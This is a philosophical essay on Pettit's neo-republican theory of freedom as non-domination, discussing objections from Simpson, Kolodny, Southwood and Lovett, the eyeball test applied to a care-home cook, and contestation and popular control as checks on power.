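Simpson thinks it doesn't help much to say that gangs that might form dominate people only slightly. Group violence can be easy to start and terrible in its effects, and Pettit has ruled out treating domination as less because the violence is unlikely. Simpson wrote the article in Ahmedabad, where he says the memory of anti-Muslim riots made the danger vivid to him. He concludes that freedom must rest partly on civic virtue, on people having the self-restraint not to join in such violence.

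Kolodny's 2023 book generalises the charge. Pettit reports that Kolodny ascribes two commitments to neo-republicans. "Possibilism" is the claim that you are dominated as soon as another will can interfere with you, whatever its disposition. "Will universality" is the claim that any kind of will can dominate, including that of a group. Together, Kolodny writes, they "close off all avenues of escape". Protection by the state doesn't help, because the state is another will, and so is any body that could check the state. Kolodny's own complaint about inferior rank is narrower because it covers only untempered rankings.

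### Teams that exist and teams that might

The best reply starts from how hard it is to act together. Ingham and Lovett argue that a collection of people lacks an ability unless its members would coordinate if each cared enough about the result. Often they wouldn't. Suppose that each of Simpson's masters values stopping the slave at 10 and loses 2 by trying, and that *p* is the chance that another master will join in. Trying is worthwhile only if 10*p* > 2, or *p* > 0.2. If each expects the others to do nothing, none will act, even if all three have come to hate him. Unlike a single master, who needs only a change of wishes, a group also needs its members to change what they expect of each other.

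Lovett uses the term "latent team" for people who have already solved this problem or are about to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the professor's students with the diners in an expensive restaurant when a homeless man comes in to use the toilet. Any diner who objected could count on the support of the other diners and the staff, and the man knows it. In a similar example from Pettit, a café full of hostile racists dominates a customer they despise if each of them knows he would have the others' support, even if nobody has said a word.

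This works for crowds of strangers, but I think it works less well for Simpson's masters, who could presumably settle the matter in a minute's conversation and may already be a latent team. Neo-republicans can safely concede that case, because three slave-owners who know one another are hardly typical of social life.

The village case is harder. After everyone has rejected caste, each villager expects the others to refuse to join an attack, so no latent team remains and the man at the well is free. Each villager faces an external obstacle to attacking him, since no villager can change what the others would do. But the villagers obstruct one another only because of their convictions. The man's freedom therefore still depends on goodwill, though this shared goodwill is more robust than one master's kindness. Simpson's conclusion about civic virtue holds to that extent.

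The reply has to rule out possible gangs without also ruling out popular control of the state. Lovett and Pettit describe citizens who vote, campaign and go to court as an actual team, since they all go along with the democratic rules despite their rival aims. But citizens have no comparable routine for resisting a government that breaks those rules. Ingham and Lovett nevertheless think that a well-ordered republic can overcome the barriers to collective action against at least some officials. This is plausible when a clear public signal, such as a cancelled election, lets each citizen expect others to protest. There is usually no such signal for attacking a particular neighbour. Where there is one, as there was when a Dalit used a well forbidden to Dalits, neo-republicans should say that domination exists, which seems right.

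In his 2026 paper, Pettit says Kolodny's argument conflates having a power with perhaps acquiring one, a distinction Pettit had drawn earlier. If it is *possible for* an existing agent to interfere with you, that is an actual fact about the agent and its relation to you. If it is only *possible that* such an agent will arise, nobody dominates you yet.

Pettit adds that an agent must be aware of its resources to have the power. On this view, people do not dominate you if they would happily combine against you but don't realise that they could. Kolodny objects that ignorance is hardly an external constraint and that the truth is likely to come out. Pettit grants that it may well come out, but says this shows only that domination is likely to begin. His reply is consistent, but it makes your freedom depend on other people not noticing that they could combine against you, which is awkward for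 a theory that emphasised robustness so heavily.

Pettit's answer about the people as a whole is stronger. Some groups, such as town councils, can make plans for whatever situation arises. Others can only carry out a limited set of plans they already have, like lifeguards trained for particular emergencies. Pettit thinks the people are a group of this second kind. They have plans for electing representatives and contesting what governments do, but none for persecuting an individual. Similarly, drivers who follow the rules of the road jointly avoid collisions, but that doesn't give them a joint power to attack cyclists. Kolodny suggests that the people could persecute someone simply by ceasing to restrain the state. Pettit replies that a group with a plan for doing something together doesn't thereby have a plan for stopping.

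Whether this is true depends on the constitution. An electorate that can strip a minority of its rights by referendum has the sort of plan that Pettit says is missing. He also concedes that a people might use its democratic powers to go beyond the constitution, as Americans did in 1787, and could conceivably turn on some of its members. He classes this as a possibility that domination will arise. So his distinction shows that the people need not dominate anyone, though not that they never do, and this is enough to answer the charge that domination is inescapable.

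### What this does to the first premise

The argument from existing domination starts from the premise that some states already have uncontrolled power over others. If mere possibility were enough for domination, we could know this premise was true without any evidence, since we can always imagine a coalition of states that would overpower any given one. But the argument would then prove far too much, because it would also apply to slavery. Every slave was at the mercy of imaginable coalitions before anyone enslaved him, and if living with those coalitions counted as accepting domination, nobody could consistently object to slavery on the ground that it dominates.

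If we set aside imaginable coalitions, the premise has to rest on agents that exist and know what they can do. States are organised to decide and act, and strong states know roughly what they could do to weak ones. A powerful state that would probably leave its neighbour alone still dominates it if only its own policy holds it back. An alliance with a joint command may also qualify as a dominating agent, because its members can largely act together. A hundred states with no common plan do not qualify, however much they could do if they had one.

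Economic power may also be a source of domination. Paul Sagar argues, as an objection to neo-republicanism, that if uncontrolled power is enough for unfreedom, then OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, makes people all over the world unfree merely because it could sharply raise prices. Bryan accepts this conclusion and takes it as a reason to regulate global markets. If Bryan is right, existing domination extends well beyond military power, though the dominators are still particular agents whose power other people could limit.

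That matters for the second premise, that most people accept the present order, including its domination. Nobody can meaningfully accept or reject a condition that every possible society would share. People can accept the power of particular states, but they may also just tolerate it because they see no way to remove it.

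## The eyeball test and the level of adequate protection

The law protects Tom better than Rosa, but that doesn't show whether either has enough protection to count as free. Pettit answers such questions with the eyeball test, which uses a person's degree of protection to judge whether or not they are free.

### Free choices and free persons

In his 2024 chapter, Pettit gives two reasons against measuring people's freedom by counting their undominated choices. Republicans have traditionally held that a free person is equally free with others, and people's totals would hardly ever be equal. The totals would also be very hard to calculate, because Pettit counts five ways in which another agent's power over even a single choice can vary. One is whether the power comes from a lucky opportunity or a lasting advantage. Another is how congenial the agent finds intrusion, which is odd in a theory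 that holds that a master's kindness doesn't make his subjects any freer.

Pettit therefore treats being a free person as a status, as citizenship was in Rome. Beaumont distinguishes two kinds of freedom in the resulting theory. "Agency-freedom" comes in degrees and grows with the breadth and depth of a person's protections. "Person-freedom" is binary, and people have it when their agency-freedom is broad and deep enough. Two people with different amounts of agency-freedom can therefore both have person-freedom.

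### Applying the test

In his 2026 paper, Pettit mentions an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her speak. Suppose the worker is Ines, a cook in a care home who wants to criticise the mayor at a public meeting. The home's owner is a friend of the mayor.

We first need to know whether speaking at the meeting falls under a basic liberty. Basic liberties must be important for living well in a particular society, and everyone must be able to exercise them at once. Pettit rules out driving on whichever side of the road one likes, because people would crash. He also rules out addressing an assembly whenever one likes, because nobody would enjoy it if everyone else were talking too, but rules of debate can create a version of this liberty that everyone can exercise. His list includes freedom of thought, religion, speech, association and movement, along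 with freedom to own property and to change jobs. It contains only "upstream" liberties, so it has no separate entry for criticising the mayor, which the liberty of saying what one thinks already covers.

How secure Ines is in this liberty depends on what the owner could do to her if he wanted to, what he would lose by doing it, and what she could do in response. Her resources matter too, since the right to sue is of little use to someone who can't pay the rent while she waits for a hearing.

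The eyeball test is then whether she is secure enough to look the owner in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Pettit's 2014 book *Just Freedom*, quoted in David V. Johnson's Bookforum review, adds that people must pass "by the most demanding local standards", and that anyone who does is a free person.

Ines clearly fails the eyeball test if the owner can dismiss her at will, there is no unemployment benefit and the nearest other employer is two hours away. The owner may be good-humoured and may never have sacked anyone over politics, but she would still be sensible to find out how he feels before she says anything about the mayor.

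She clearly passes the test if the law forbids dismissal for political speech, a free tribunal can return her to her job within weeks, and benefits cover her rent meanwhile. The owner can still be cold to her or leave her out of the Christmas lunch, but Pettit wrote in 2026 that passing doesn't require absolute insulation. People may need no protection against trivial penalties, and social norms or the prospect of ostracism may be enough to restrain the powerful. The norms would have to be strong, though. In Pettit's 1996 example, mild censure from the neighbours did not stop a violent husband from dominating his wife.

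In a borderline version, the law forbids political dismissals, but the tribunal takes a year to decide and awards twenty weeks' pay instead of giving the job back. Two equally prudent cooks might make different choices about whether to speak at the meeting. The test applies the "most demanding" standards, so if some people in the town reasonably think that twenty weeks' pay leaves a cook with reason to keep quiet, and others disagree, the stricter view prevails and Ines fails. Tom, protected only by a weak fine, presumably fails too.

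### Reasons for fear, not feelings

Johnson calls the test "hopelessly subjective". He thinks he could look the investor Warren Buffett in the eye and feel like an equal, although Buffett has $58 billion and Johnson will never have a million. But the passage he quotes is about having *reason* for fear, and it excludes "excessive timidity".

Pettit adds in a note to his 2026 paper that a timid woman is free even if she fears people who can do nothing to her, while a defiant slave is unfree even if he fears nobody. He also doesn't count reasons for deference other than a power to interfere, such as wanting someone's affection or patronage. Someone who learns only afterwards that another person had power over her basic liberties was still unfree at the time. Whether Johnson passes the test with Buffett therefore depends on what Buffett could do to him, however comfortable the two might be over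 lunch.

Southwood (2015), in *Republican Justice*, raises a related objection. Members of a despised minority may have enough legal protection to be free and still feel humiliated, because they have absorbed the majority's contempt. Other people may live under domination and keep their self-respect, perhaps because they have had to toughen themselves. Southwood suggests that a test about looking people in the eye may lead us to guard against humiliation instead of domination. The image does encourage that mistake, but Pettit's wording rules it out. Part of the objection still stands, because the minority's humiliation is also bad and the test can't detect it. Kolodny's theory handles this case better, because it covers unmerited differences in regard as well as differences in power.

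It is less clear whether people need to know about their protection. According to Southwood, Pettit's 2012 book *On the People's Terms* made being a free person a "publicly established and acknowledged status". In 2026 Pettit compares protective laws to antibodies, which make someone immune just by being present. The comparison slightly overstates what a law does just by existing. An antibody works even if nobody knows about it, but a law against political dismissals restrains the care home's owner only if he knows about it or somebody would tell him in time. Ines may be safe even if she doesn't know about the law.

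### Domination of a choice and domination of a person

The owner also decides what Ines wears in the kitchen, and she has no say. Pettit holds that domination is unquestionably objectionable when, and only when, it reaches someone's basic liberties and so becomes domination of the person. If the owner controls only her kitchen clothes, he dominates some of Ines's choices without dominating her, but he does dominate her if he can also punish her for her politics.

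Pettit leaves open whether domination on the milder side of this line is bad. He writes only that the domination of a choice "may" always be pro tanto bad, and later in the same 2026 paper he describes domination that spares the basic liberties as "not a bad, or not so grievous a bad". "Indubitably" also expresses how sure we can be, so domination that falls short of the line might still be objectionable, with more room for argument about it. On any of these readings, someone can consistently tolerate the rule about aprons but not political dismissals.

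This partly answers Gaus's complaint, discussed in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, that neo-republicans have to treat barely felt constraints as sources of unfreedom. They can reply that such constraints reduce freedom in a choice without making anyone an unfree person. This reply doesn't cover Gaus's example of the general with missiles, though, because the general could do his neighbours very serious harm whether or not they feel constrained.

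### Why there is a ceiling

A just state must bring everyone up to the adequate level of protection, but people can't demand more than that from the state as a matter of justice. The state could always do more for Ines. It could send an inspector to the care home and then another to check on the first, and political dismissals would still be possible. If justice required the state to remove every trace of domination, the state's task would never end, and it would need alarming powers to keep trying. Southwood quotes Pettit's remark that theories that require the removal of more unfairness than his own does "often seem like moral fantasies".

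Jørgensen, in *Care and its constraints*, reads Pettit's heuristics and constraints as ways to limit the care the state must provide, and objects that they work only if we think of citizens as able-minded adults. Small children and many frail old people don't fit that description. A resident with advanced dementia in the home where Ines cooks will never deal with the staff as an equal, however good the law is, so the eyeball test gives little idea of when the state has done enough for that resident. Pettit could use a different standard for such people, but then the eyeball test would no longer set the general limit on the state's task.

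There can also be reasons to protect people beyond what justice demands. Pettit (2017), in *Political realism meets civic republicanism*, treats the equal enjoyment of non-domination as a scalar value, so we can rank imperfect societies by how many people are likely to enjoy it, how intensely and over what range of choices. This ranking is useful for comparing cases that the eyeball test doesn't distinguish. If a government cuts the tribunal's delay from three years to one, Ines may fail the test both before and after, but her position has improved. Protection beyond the adequate level could still be worth having, though it would compete with hospitals and schools for money and would no longer have priority as a demand of justice.

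The ceiling also applies much more clearly to depth than to breadth. For depth, Pettit asks only for enough protection to remove good reasons for fear and deference. For breadth, he says that a set of liberties is too narrow if it leaves out choices that everyone could exercise and enjoy together, because some people could then dominate others in those choices. Taken literally, this standard might make Ines's choice of apron a basic liberty, since all cooks could choose their own aprons without getting in each other's way. Pettit avoids this by requiring that basic liberties be important for functioning in one's society, but how important they must be is another matter of degree.

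The test also risks being circular. In the 2024 chapter, Pettit uses the eyeball test to decide which liberties people need, and in 2026 he says that the relevant fear must come from another's power over their basic liberties. If liberties are basic because people need them to pass the test, and passing the test means having no reason for fear about the basic liberties, then the test can't settle whether a choice about aprons is a basic liberty. We must first judge independently which choices matter for living well. Pettit offers a standard for this, but he calls it intuitive, and people's intuitions about the good life differ.

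### Inequality above the line

The eyeball test has had a mixed reception. Bögner, Elgert and Iselt (2015), in *Focusing on the Eyeball Test*, call it "a problematic testing device", and Southwood doubts that it can play the role Pettit gives it. Southwood notes that a demand for non-domination alone leaves it vague which choices need protection, how the state should protect them, and to what standard. Pettit's standard combines a threshold of protected choice with equality of status, and Southwood argues that these don't fit together.

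In Southwood's example, labour law protects full-time workers better than casual ones, although both are above the threshold. The full-time workers seem to have a less dominated status. If "affluent" means having more than a certain amount of money, everyone above that amount is affluent, but not *equally* affluent. Southwood thinks the same holds for free persons, because their status depends on something that comes in degrees.

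The analogy isn't decisive. Rawls pointed out that all the points inside a circle are equally inside it, even though some are closer to the edge. Whether being a free person is more like being affluent or being inside the circle depends on what the extra protection does. A full-time cook with stronger rights than Ines can't use the difference against her. The two can look each other in the eye, and if both are above the threshold, each can also look the owner in the eye. Differences above the threshold are harmless only as long as they don't give one person power over another, as the stronger shield in Beaumont's image does by letting its holder push the other person around.

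Southwood also argues that people might pass the eyeball test while far below Pettit's threshold, provided they were all equally badly off. If some were dominated at work and others at home, they might all be able to look one another in the eye as equals. But to pass the test, a woman whose husband dominates her must be able to look *him* in the eye, and having a colleague who is dominated by a boss doesn't help her do that. If people all had power over one another, they might have no reason to defer to each other but plenty of reason to fear each other, and the test requires the absence of both deference and fear.

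Unfairness is harder for Pettit to deal with. Southwood imagines two people who are both above the threshold, one of them much richer because his grandparents were rich. Johnson similarly grants that good laws could stop Buffett from infringing his freedom, but says that such a vast inequality would still seem unfair. Pettit replies that republican justice would in practice rule out enormous gaps in wealth, because they bring power with them. Smaller gaps would remain, however, and Southwood points out that a somewhat higher inheritance tax is hardly a moral fantasy. Southwood also suggests that Pettit could admit that such a society is to some extent unjust and say that his theory is instead about what the state ought to do. That seems reasonable. We could then use the eyeball test to judge whether someone has enough protection from domination, without expecting it to cover everything that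 is wrong with a society.

### Local standards

The level of protection Pettit requires varies between societies. In his 2017 article, he compares avoiding domination with avoiding poverty. For Adam Smith, to avoid poverty was to have enough to live without shame before others. The ancient Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen, but a labourer in Smith's time would have been ashamed to go out without a linen shirt. Similarly, the protection people need to look one another in the eye varies with "local culture, technology and expectations".

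Habit raises the standard for linen shirts, but it can easily lower the standard for protection against domination. Where wives have always deferred to their husbands, people may think a sensible wife has no reason to worry about her husband's power. Haugaard and Pettit, in a published exchange about power, agree that some social structures, including private property, come to look natural and therefore less open to challenge. Asking for the most demanding local standard helps if there are at least a few local dissidents, but not if everyone has got used to the same arrangements.

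The worry is less serious if we separate local facts from local opinions. Losing a job does far more harm in a town with one employer and no benefits than in a rich city, and gossip can ruin someone where marriages depend on reputation. Protection must reflect such facts. It should not depend on what people think a cook or a wife ought to put up with, because then those who had been dominated longest would be counted as needing the least protection. Pettit doesn't clearly separate the two when he says that local standards gauge what counts as a "good reason" for fear, and his mention of expectations seems to make the standard depend partly on opinion.

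His demand for equality limits the damage. Free persons must have the same basic liberties with the same adequate security, so a society fails if it lets husbands but not wives choose their friends, even if no wife objects. The care home's owner can criticise the mayor without risking his livelihood, so if Ines can't, the town fails too, even if everyone there considers this normal. But equality doesn't help where everyone is equally exposed and equally used to it, as in a village where any resident could get any other shunned by starting a rumour. To criticise that village, we need some idea of what people have reason to fear that doesn't come from the villagers.

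### Is the line discovered or drawn?

Ines would fail the eyeball test if the tribunal awarded her nothing and pass if it quickly gave her back her job. The answer changes somewhere in between, but it is hard to believe that one extra week's pay could turn an unfree person into a free one. Similarly, one extra hair doesn't stop a person from being bald, yet few people conclude that nobody is bald. A threshold can be vague and still leave clear cases on either side. The word "indubitably" suits such a threshold quite well, because it commits Pettit to a firm verdict only where there is no real doubt.

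Pettit chooses the general position of the line for a moral reason, because the meaning of "free person" doesn't settle it alone. Beaumont contrasts two assumptions about how much protection a free person needs. On the Equality Assumption, which Pettit adopts, a free person needs as much as everyone could have equally, and no more. On the Inequality Assumption, a free person needs more than that, which means having power over others. A Roman slave-owner might have found the second assumption natural, and someone who thought only masters were free wouldn't have misunderstood the word. Pettit rejects the Inequality Assumption because he wants an ideal that everyone can share and that we can defend morally.

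Beaumont's formula also draws a different line from the eyeball test, since the most protection that everyone could have equally may be well above the amount that removes good reasons for fear. A rich country could perhaps give every worker three independent tribunals, though one would be enough for Ines to look the owner in the eye. If the line is at the equal maximum, the state's task has almost no upper limit. Pettit's more recent work favours the lower line for depth of protection, and only the lower line lets him say that people can have enough.

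Once we accept that people should be able to deal with one another as equals, much of the rest is a matter of fact. We can find out whether the owner may sack Ines, how long the tribunal takes, and what she would live on. These facts settle the clear cases. In unclear cases, we can also use them to see what would help. A faster tribunal would bring Ines closer to passing the eyeball test, but a more cheerful employer would not. A vague line can be principled in the sense that its purpose explains why cases fall where they do and which changes matter.

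Informed people may still disagree about cases within a range, say from ten to thirty weeks' pay. Using the strictest local standard narrows the range but can't eliminate it, because we must then decide which standards are reasonable enough to count. If the most nervous person in town set the standard, nobody would ever count as free. Pettit excludes excessive timidity, but it is also unclear how much timidity is excessive.

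Someone has to pick a figure, as legislators do for drink-driving. Pettit expects constitutions and statutes to specify the basic liberties in fairly abstract terms, with judges continually working out the details. Within the band, the choice of figure is a stipulation, and nineteen weeks might have done as well as twenty. No one could reasonably stipulate that zero compensation was adequate. But a legislature full of employers would probably settle near ten weeks and one full of cooks near thirty, so it matters a good deal whether Ines can challenge the figure.

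## Contestation and control as checks on power

Pettit uses the eyeball test for people's dealings with one another. The test is less useful for judging the state, which taxes Ines, could imprison her, and decides how many weeks' pay a tribunal may award. If domination depended only on how much power an agent has, every state would dominate its citizens far more than any employer dominates its workers.

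Neo-republicans therefore also judge whether a power dominates people by whether those people can check its use. The tax office takes a fifth of Ines's wages, but it may not dominate her, because it acts under a published law and she can appeal. The care home's owner may be able to dock only an afternoon's pay, but he dominates her if nobody can make him give it back.

### From tracking interests to control

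Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, notes a change in how Pettit describes such a check. In 1997 Pettit held that interference is non-arbitrary to the extent that something forces the interfering party to track the "interests and ideas" of the people it interferes with. Only interests that they would avow in public counted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that only a public discussion in which people speak for themselves could show whether a power was arbitrary. Contestability is therefore important because it is the standing ability of those subject to a power to challenge its use and have the challenge take effect.

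By 2012, in *On the People's Terms*, Pettit preferred the word "uncontrolled" to "arbitrary", partly because "arbitrary" sounds like a moral criticism. According to Moen, another reason was that people often call an action arbitrary when it breaks established rules, but the rules may themselves go against the interests of those who live under them.

The change is substantive. Suppose a conscientious ministry in the mother country dismisses a colonial governor whenever he neglects the colonists' interests. The threat of dismissal forces him to track their interests, so by the 1997 definition his power over them is not arbitrary. But the colonists have no control over him, and they could do nothing if the ministry stopped caring about them.

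Samuel Arnold and John Harris still prefer the interest-tracking view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Lovett's worry that, once we know what the common good is, this view leaves no separate complaint about domination. That seems too quick, since we could know what is good for the colonists and still wonder what would make the governor act on it. The ministry is a bigger problem for Arnold and Harris. They could answer that something must force the ministry too, but unless the colonists can do some of that forcing, their safety ultimately depends on someone's goodwill.

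### Influence and direction

Dzoba's *Guarding Against Imperium* quotes Pettit's 2012 definition of control, which has two parts. People must have influence over the process that leads to a result, and they must use it to push the process in a direction they want, so that their influence makes "a designed difference". For example, if a state let the last digit of the total vote decide which law to pass, every voter would have influence, because one more ballot changes the digit, but nobody could steer the result.

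It is hard for one citizen among millions to steer the state. Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, begins with a friend who keeps your passport on your instructions, much as Bob kept Andrea's keys. Pettit admits that the state is different because you didn't set it up, you share it with everyone else, and you and they never agreed on its terms. He replies that people live under states as a result of history, and that anyone who wanted more control than others have would be seeking power over those others. He thinks it is enough that everyone has equal access to the system of influence that produces the terms, and that everyone is ready to accept them.

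People who argue about the minimum wage have to appeal to considerations that their opponents also think relevant, such as fairness or efficiency, even if the two sides weigh them differently. Pettit thinks these shared considerations become standards that rule out many policies. A committee that respected these standards purely by choice would still dominate everyone, so other people must be able to use elections, independent auditors, courts, the press and street protests to make it hard for the committee to violate them.

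He rejects two simpler ideas, consent and majority command. Consent is not enough because people can agree to enter a relationship that then dominates them, as people who signed slave contracts in Rome did. Being free to leave a country doesn't help much either when other countries control their borders and may dominate their own people. Majority command fails because it puts the outvoted under a will that isn't theirs.

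Dzoba objects that Pettit's model leaves ordinary citizens poorly equipped to direct the state. Legislators have a kind of influence that voters lack, and nothing guarantees that voters' influence will shape the laws. He wants citizens to have institutional means of checking officials and affecting legislation more directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related argument that hardly any individual controls a modern state in a meaningful sense, and that requiring only a fair share of control brings a moral notion into a definition meant to be descriptive.

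Pettit could say "equal" instead of "fair", since we can measure whether shares of control are equal without deciding whether they are just. But in a country of ten million voters, an equal share is one ten-millionth, which by itself protects nobody. If Ines is safe from the state, it must be because of how the whole system tends to treat people in her position.

### The tough-luck test

Pettit's test of whether popular control is good enough is whether citizens can see an unwelcome decision as bad luck rather than the work of a hostile or partial will. His 2026 paper gives the example of a state that decides to build a prison in someone's backyard. If the system of popular control is good enough, Pettit thinks, even the people next to the prison have good reason to regard it as "just tough luck". They may be angry, as they might be about a flood, but they have no cause to resent anyone.

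Like the eyeball test, this test depends on reasons rather than feelings. The system can pass if the neighbours wrongly suspect a vendetta. It can pass even if an official did dislike them, provided that the system, working properly, would have put the prison there anyway.

That proviso makes the test hard to apply. Suppose a town has ten districts, and over the years the council puts a prison, a waste plant and a bus depot in the same one. If the council had drawn lots, the chance that all three would land in that particular district would be one in a thousand, so the residents have some reason to suspect more than bad luck. The council can answer that it chose the district because land there is cheap, and the residents may reply that the waste plant made it cheap. The procedure is easier to examine than the pattern. One can check whether the residents had a hearing, whether anyone with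 the power to stop the plan had to answer them, and whether the council would have applied the same criteria to the mayor's street.

Voting alone would not pass the test. Pettit distinguishes a state's discriminatory power to treat individuals as it likes, even when their cases are alike, from its discretionary power to impose whatever uniform laws it likes. He relies on the rule of law and judges independent of the government to check discriminatory power, and on elections together with contestation to check discretionary power. Contestation lets any individual or group challenge the government in the people's name. Elections mostly let majorities direct the government, so a minority that loses every vote needs some way to stop a decision, or at least to make the majority justify it.

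### Rules without a vote

In *What counts as arbitrary power?*, Lovett defends a rival account, usually called procedural. On his view, power is arbitrary unless it is "reliably constrained by effective rules, procedures, or goals" that everyone concerned knows about. The people subject to the power need not have had any say in the rules.

Lovett supports this with a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes at length. One group in a society holds most of the power and uses it over the other groups without constraint. The weaker groups cannot challenge its position, so they ask only that it write its privileges down and let independent judges enforce them impartially. The powerful group agrees, since the rules will favour it anyway. Lovett thinks the weaker groups now suffer less domination. They have clear reason to want the change, since they now know what the powerful group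 may do to them and can plan their lives around it.

Lovett once accepted that Jim Crow and South African apartheid might have stopped dominating people altogether if officials had strictly followed explicit rules, though he would still have condemned both as oppressive. To most critics, this looks like a refutation of his account of domination. Under a perfectly administered apartheid code, a black South African would have had no vote or other means of changing the code, while white voters could have made it harsher at the next election. "Domination" seems to be the best word for that condition.

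Both sides have a point, and treating domination as a matter of degree shows what each gets right. Suppose a new rule allows a master to put his servant in the stocks but forbids him to whip her. The master no longer decides alone what happens to her, so his power over her has fallen, whoever made the rule, though not necessarily to zero. But the rule doesn't limit what the masters can do together by rewriting it, and following common rules may make them better able to act as a group. Lovett later wrote, in 2022, that any public constraint on one group's ability to frustrate another's choices "might count as suitable" for reducing domination, a claim that is much easier to accept.

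The procedural view also handles some cases better than Pettit's does. A foreign resident usually has no vote, but she can take her landlord to court, and it would be strange to deny that this makes her freer just because she had no part in making the law. Lovett also treats whether democracy reduces domination as an empirical question, whereas Pettit comes close to making it true by definition. Still, the foreign resident and the black South African both lack any way to contest the rules themselves. The judges in Lovett's case can hear complaints that someone has broken the code, but not complaints about its content.

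### The parts of contestability

Whatever the rules say, Ines can contest a dismissal only if several things are in place, each of which can be missing or present to varying degrees.

| Part | Missing if | Stronger if |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Ines can't find out why she lost her job | the owner must give detailed written reasons at once |
| Access to a forum | the law gives her no right to bring a case | fees are low and hearings come quickly |
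| Independent judge | the owner hears the case or can sack whoever does | he has less say over the judge's appointment, pay and career |
| Binding remedy | the tribunal can only make recommendations | its orders undo more of the harm, and the owner obeys them |
| Safety from reprisal | the penalty for complaining outweighs anything she could win | the owner finds it harder to punish her or her witnesses |

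A high score on one part can't make up for the absence of another. If the tribunal is expert, cheap and fast but the owner may ignore its orders, Ines can air her grievance but has no check on him. So it is more natural to multiply the scores than to add them. Suppose each of the five parts works nine times in ten when she has a good case, and that failures in one are unrelated to failures in another. Her chance of success is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If four parts worked perfectly but the judge was fair only one time in five, her chance would be 20%, and spending money on faster hearings wouldn't raise it.

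Some of the parts exist only if a legal condition is met, but their value still varies by degree. Ines must have a legal right to bring a case, and the ruling must be legally binding rather than advisory. Even then, a right to a hearing is worth less if the hearing is three years away, and some complaints are too small to be worth raising. A binding judgment is worth little if nobody can enforce it, which was the International Court of Justice's difficulty in *Nicaragua v. United States*. Information and safety from reprisal vary more gradually, with no comparable legal condition.

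If any part of contestability is missing, the powerful party faces no effective challenge of this kind, and we can tell this without choosing a figure. When every part is present, how much contestability is enough is as vague as how many weeks' pay are enough.

Hickey's *Legitimacy—not Justice—and the Case for Judicial Review* responds to sceptics who accuse defenders of judicial review of thinking that judges know best. A republican defence doesn't need that claim. The judge may know less about care homes than the owner does, but her independence still makes her a check on him, because she is a different person and he can't replace her.

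Pettit points out that any system leaves room for civil disobedience, even where official forms of contestation are weak. People can protest by openly breaking a law and accepting the punishment, but they can't make anyone rule on their complaint, and the penalty is certain. Pettit also argues that so far as a state is legitimate, citizens should contest its laws only within the system. If it is not legitimate, they may try to replace the regime, provided that the consequences are acceptable.

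### Restraint that the powerful can lift

In 1766 the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act after the American colonists complained, but it also passed the Declaratory Act, which claimed "full power and authority to make laws and statutes" binding the colonists. Pettit uses the episode to show why a concession doesn't end domination. The colonists got what they asked for, but Parliament granted it as a master might, and could take it back.

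The same goes for good character. Pettit compares a benevolent ruler, who behaves well because he happens to want a good name in the history books, with a virtuous one, who would behave well even if doing so stopped being attractive. The virtuous ruler is more reliable, but he could still become corrupt or give in to temptation, and his subjects would have no recourse. Lovett agrees with Pettit here, despite their dispute about rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neo-republicans deny that self-regulation by the powerful can even reduce domination. Pettit requires "external checks that remove or replace the interference option", though he makes an exception for inner obstacles as disabling as a deep-seated neurosis.

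A powerful party can accept a check voluntarily, because the origin of the restraint matters less than who can lift it. If the care home's owner tells his staff that he will never sack anyone over politics, Ines is relying on his word. If he chooses to sign a contract to that effect with her union, and a court will enforce it, he can no longer change his mind alone. A promise that he may withdraw at, say, six months' notice falls between the two. Pettit's rule sounds absolute, but such a promise still protects Ines more than the speech to the staff does, because she could use the six months to find another job or organise her colleagues.

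### Norms and vigilance

A social norm can act as an external check without any official to enforce it. If the owner sacked Ines for criticising the mayor, the town's doctors might stop recommending his home, and he couldn't prevent that. A norm that he follows only because he believes in it is not an external check, since nothing would restrain him if he stopped believing in it. But norms that depend on other people's reactions may not protect someone whom others don't care about. If Ines is a newcomer whom nobody likes, the doctors may keep recommending the home, whereas a court would still have to hear her case.

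In *Domination and enforcement*, Guillery applies the demand for external checks to the state itself. He imagines a stateless society whose members voluntarily follow shared rules, including rules about how to make and apply rules. Neo-republicans would say that these people still dominate one another, because any of them could stop complying. A state improves on this only if it gives people control that doesn't depend on the cooperation of the powerful, and Guillery argues that no state can. He concludes that we may need a state because real people are less well behaved, but that freedom doesn't inherently require one.

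Moen raises a more practical version of the same difficulty. Laws protect people only if officials are willing to apply them. Pettit answers that citizens must keep officials in line, and he endorses the eighteenth-century saying that the price of liberty is "eternal vigilance". But citizens stay vigilant because of social norms, and norms change, so Moen argues that people still depend on one another's wills. He adds that very strong protection would need citizens with a taste for politics, and that a state that tried to produce them could not have the neutrality between views of how to live that Pettit wants.

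Moen is right that no institution can survive if everyone stops caring about it. But depending on many people is very different from depending on a master, who needs only to change his own mind. An official who breaks the law has to reckon with judges, colleagues, journalists and voters, who won't all change their minds because he does. Guillery's conclusion is compatible with this. Ines needs control that doesn't depend on what her employer is willing to do, and that is possible even if control always depends partly on what people are willing to do.

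Not everyone has to be vigilant, either. Suppose that only twenty people in a town of 20,000 follow the council closely, and that each has a 10% chance of spotting a given abuse. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is 88%. Everyone else can live a life that has nothing to do with politics, which greatly weakens Moen's point about neutrality. Contestability further reduces the need for vigilance, because people usually notice decisions that hurt them, even if they have no special civic virtue. The calculation fails if all twenty read the same newspaper and it misses the story. Someone must also act on the abuse once it is noticed, which the calculation doesn't cover.

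To check power in an emergency, people need routines that were already in place before it. Pettit in effect makes this point when he criticises Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century writer who argued that a despot's subjects could bring him down simply by ceasing to obey. Pettit objects that the subjects have no joint plan for ceasing to obey. Citizens who had let their courts, unions and elections decay would be in much the same position, however alert they were.

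How much power someone has also affects how well others can check it. A tribunal and a few attentive neighbours may be enough to restrain a man who owns one care home. If he also bought the local newspaper and the town's only factory, the law on dismissals would be the same, but Ines would have trouble finding a witness to testify against him.

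## Other thresholds, and small powers that add up

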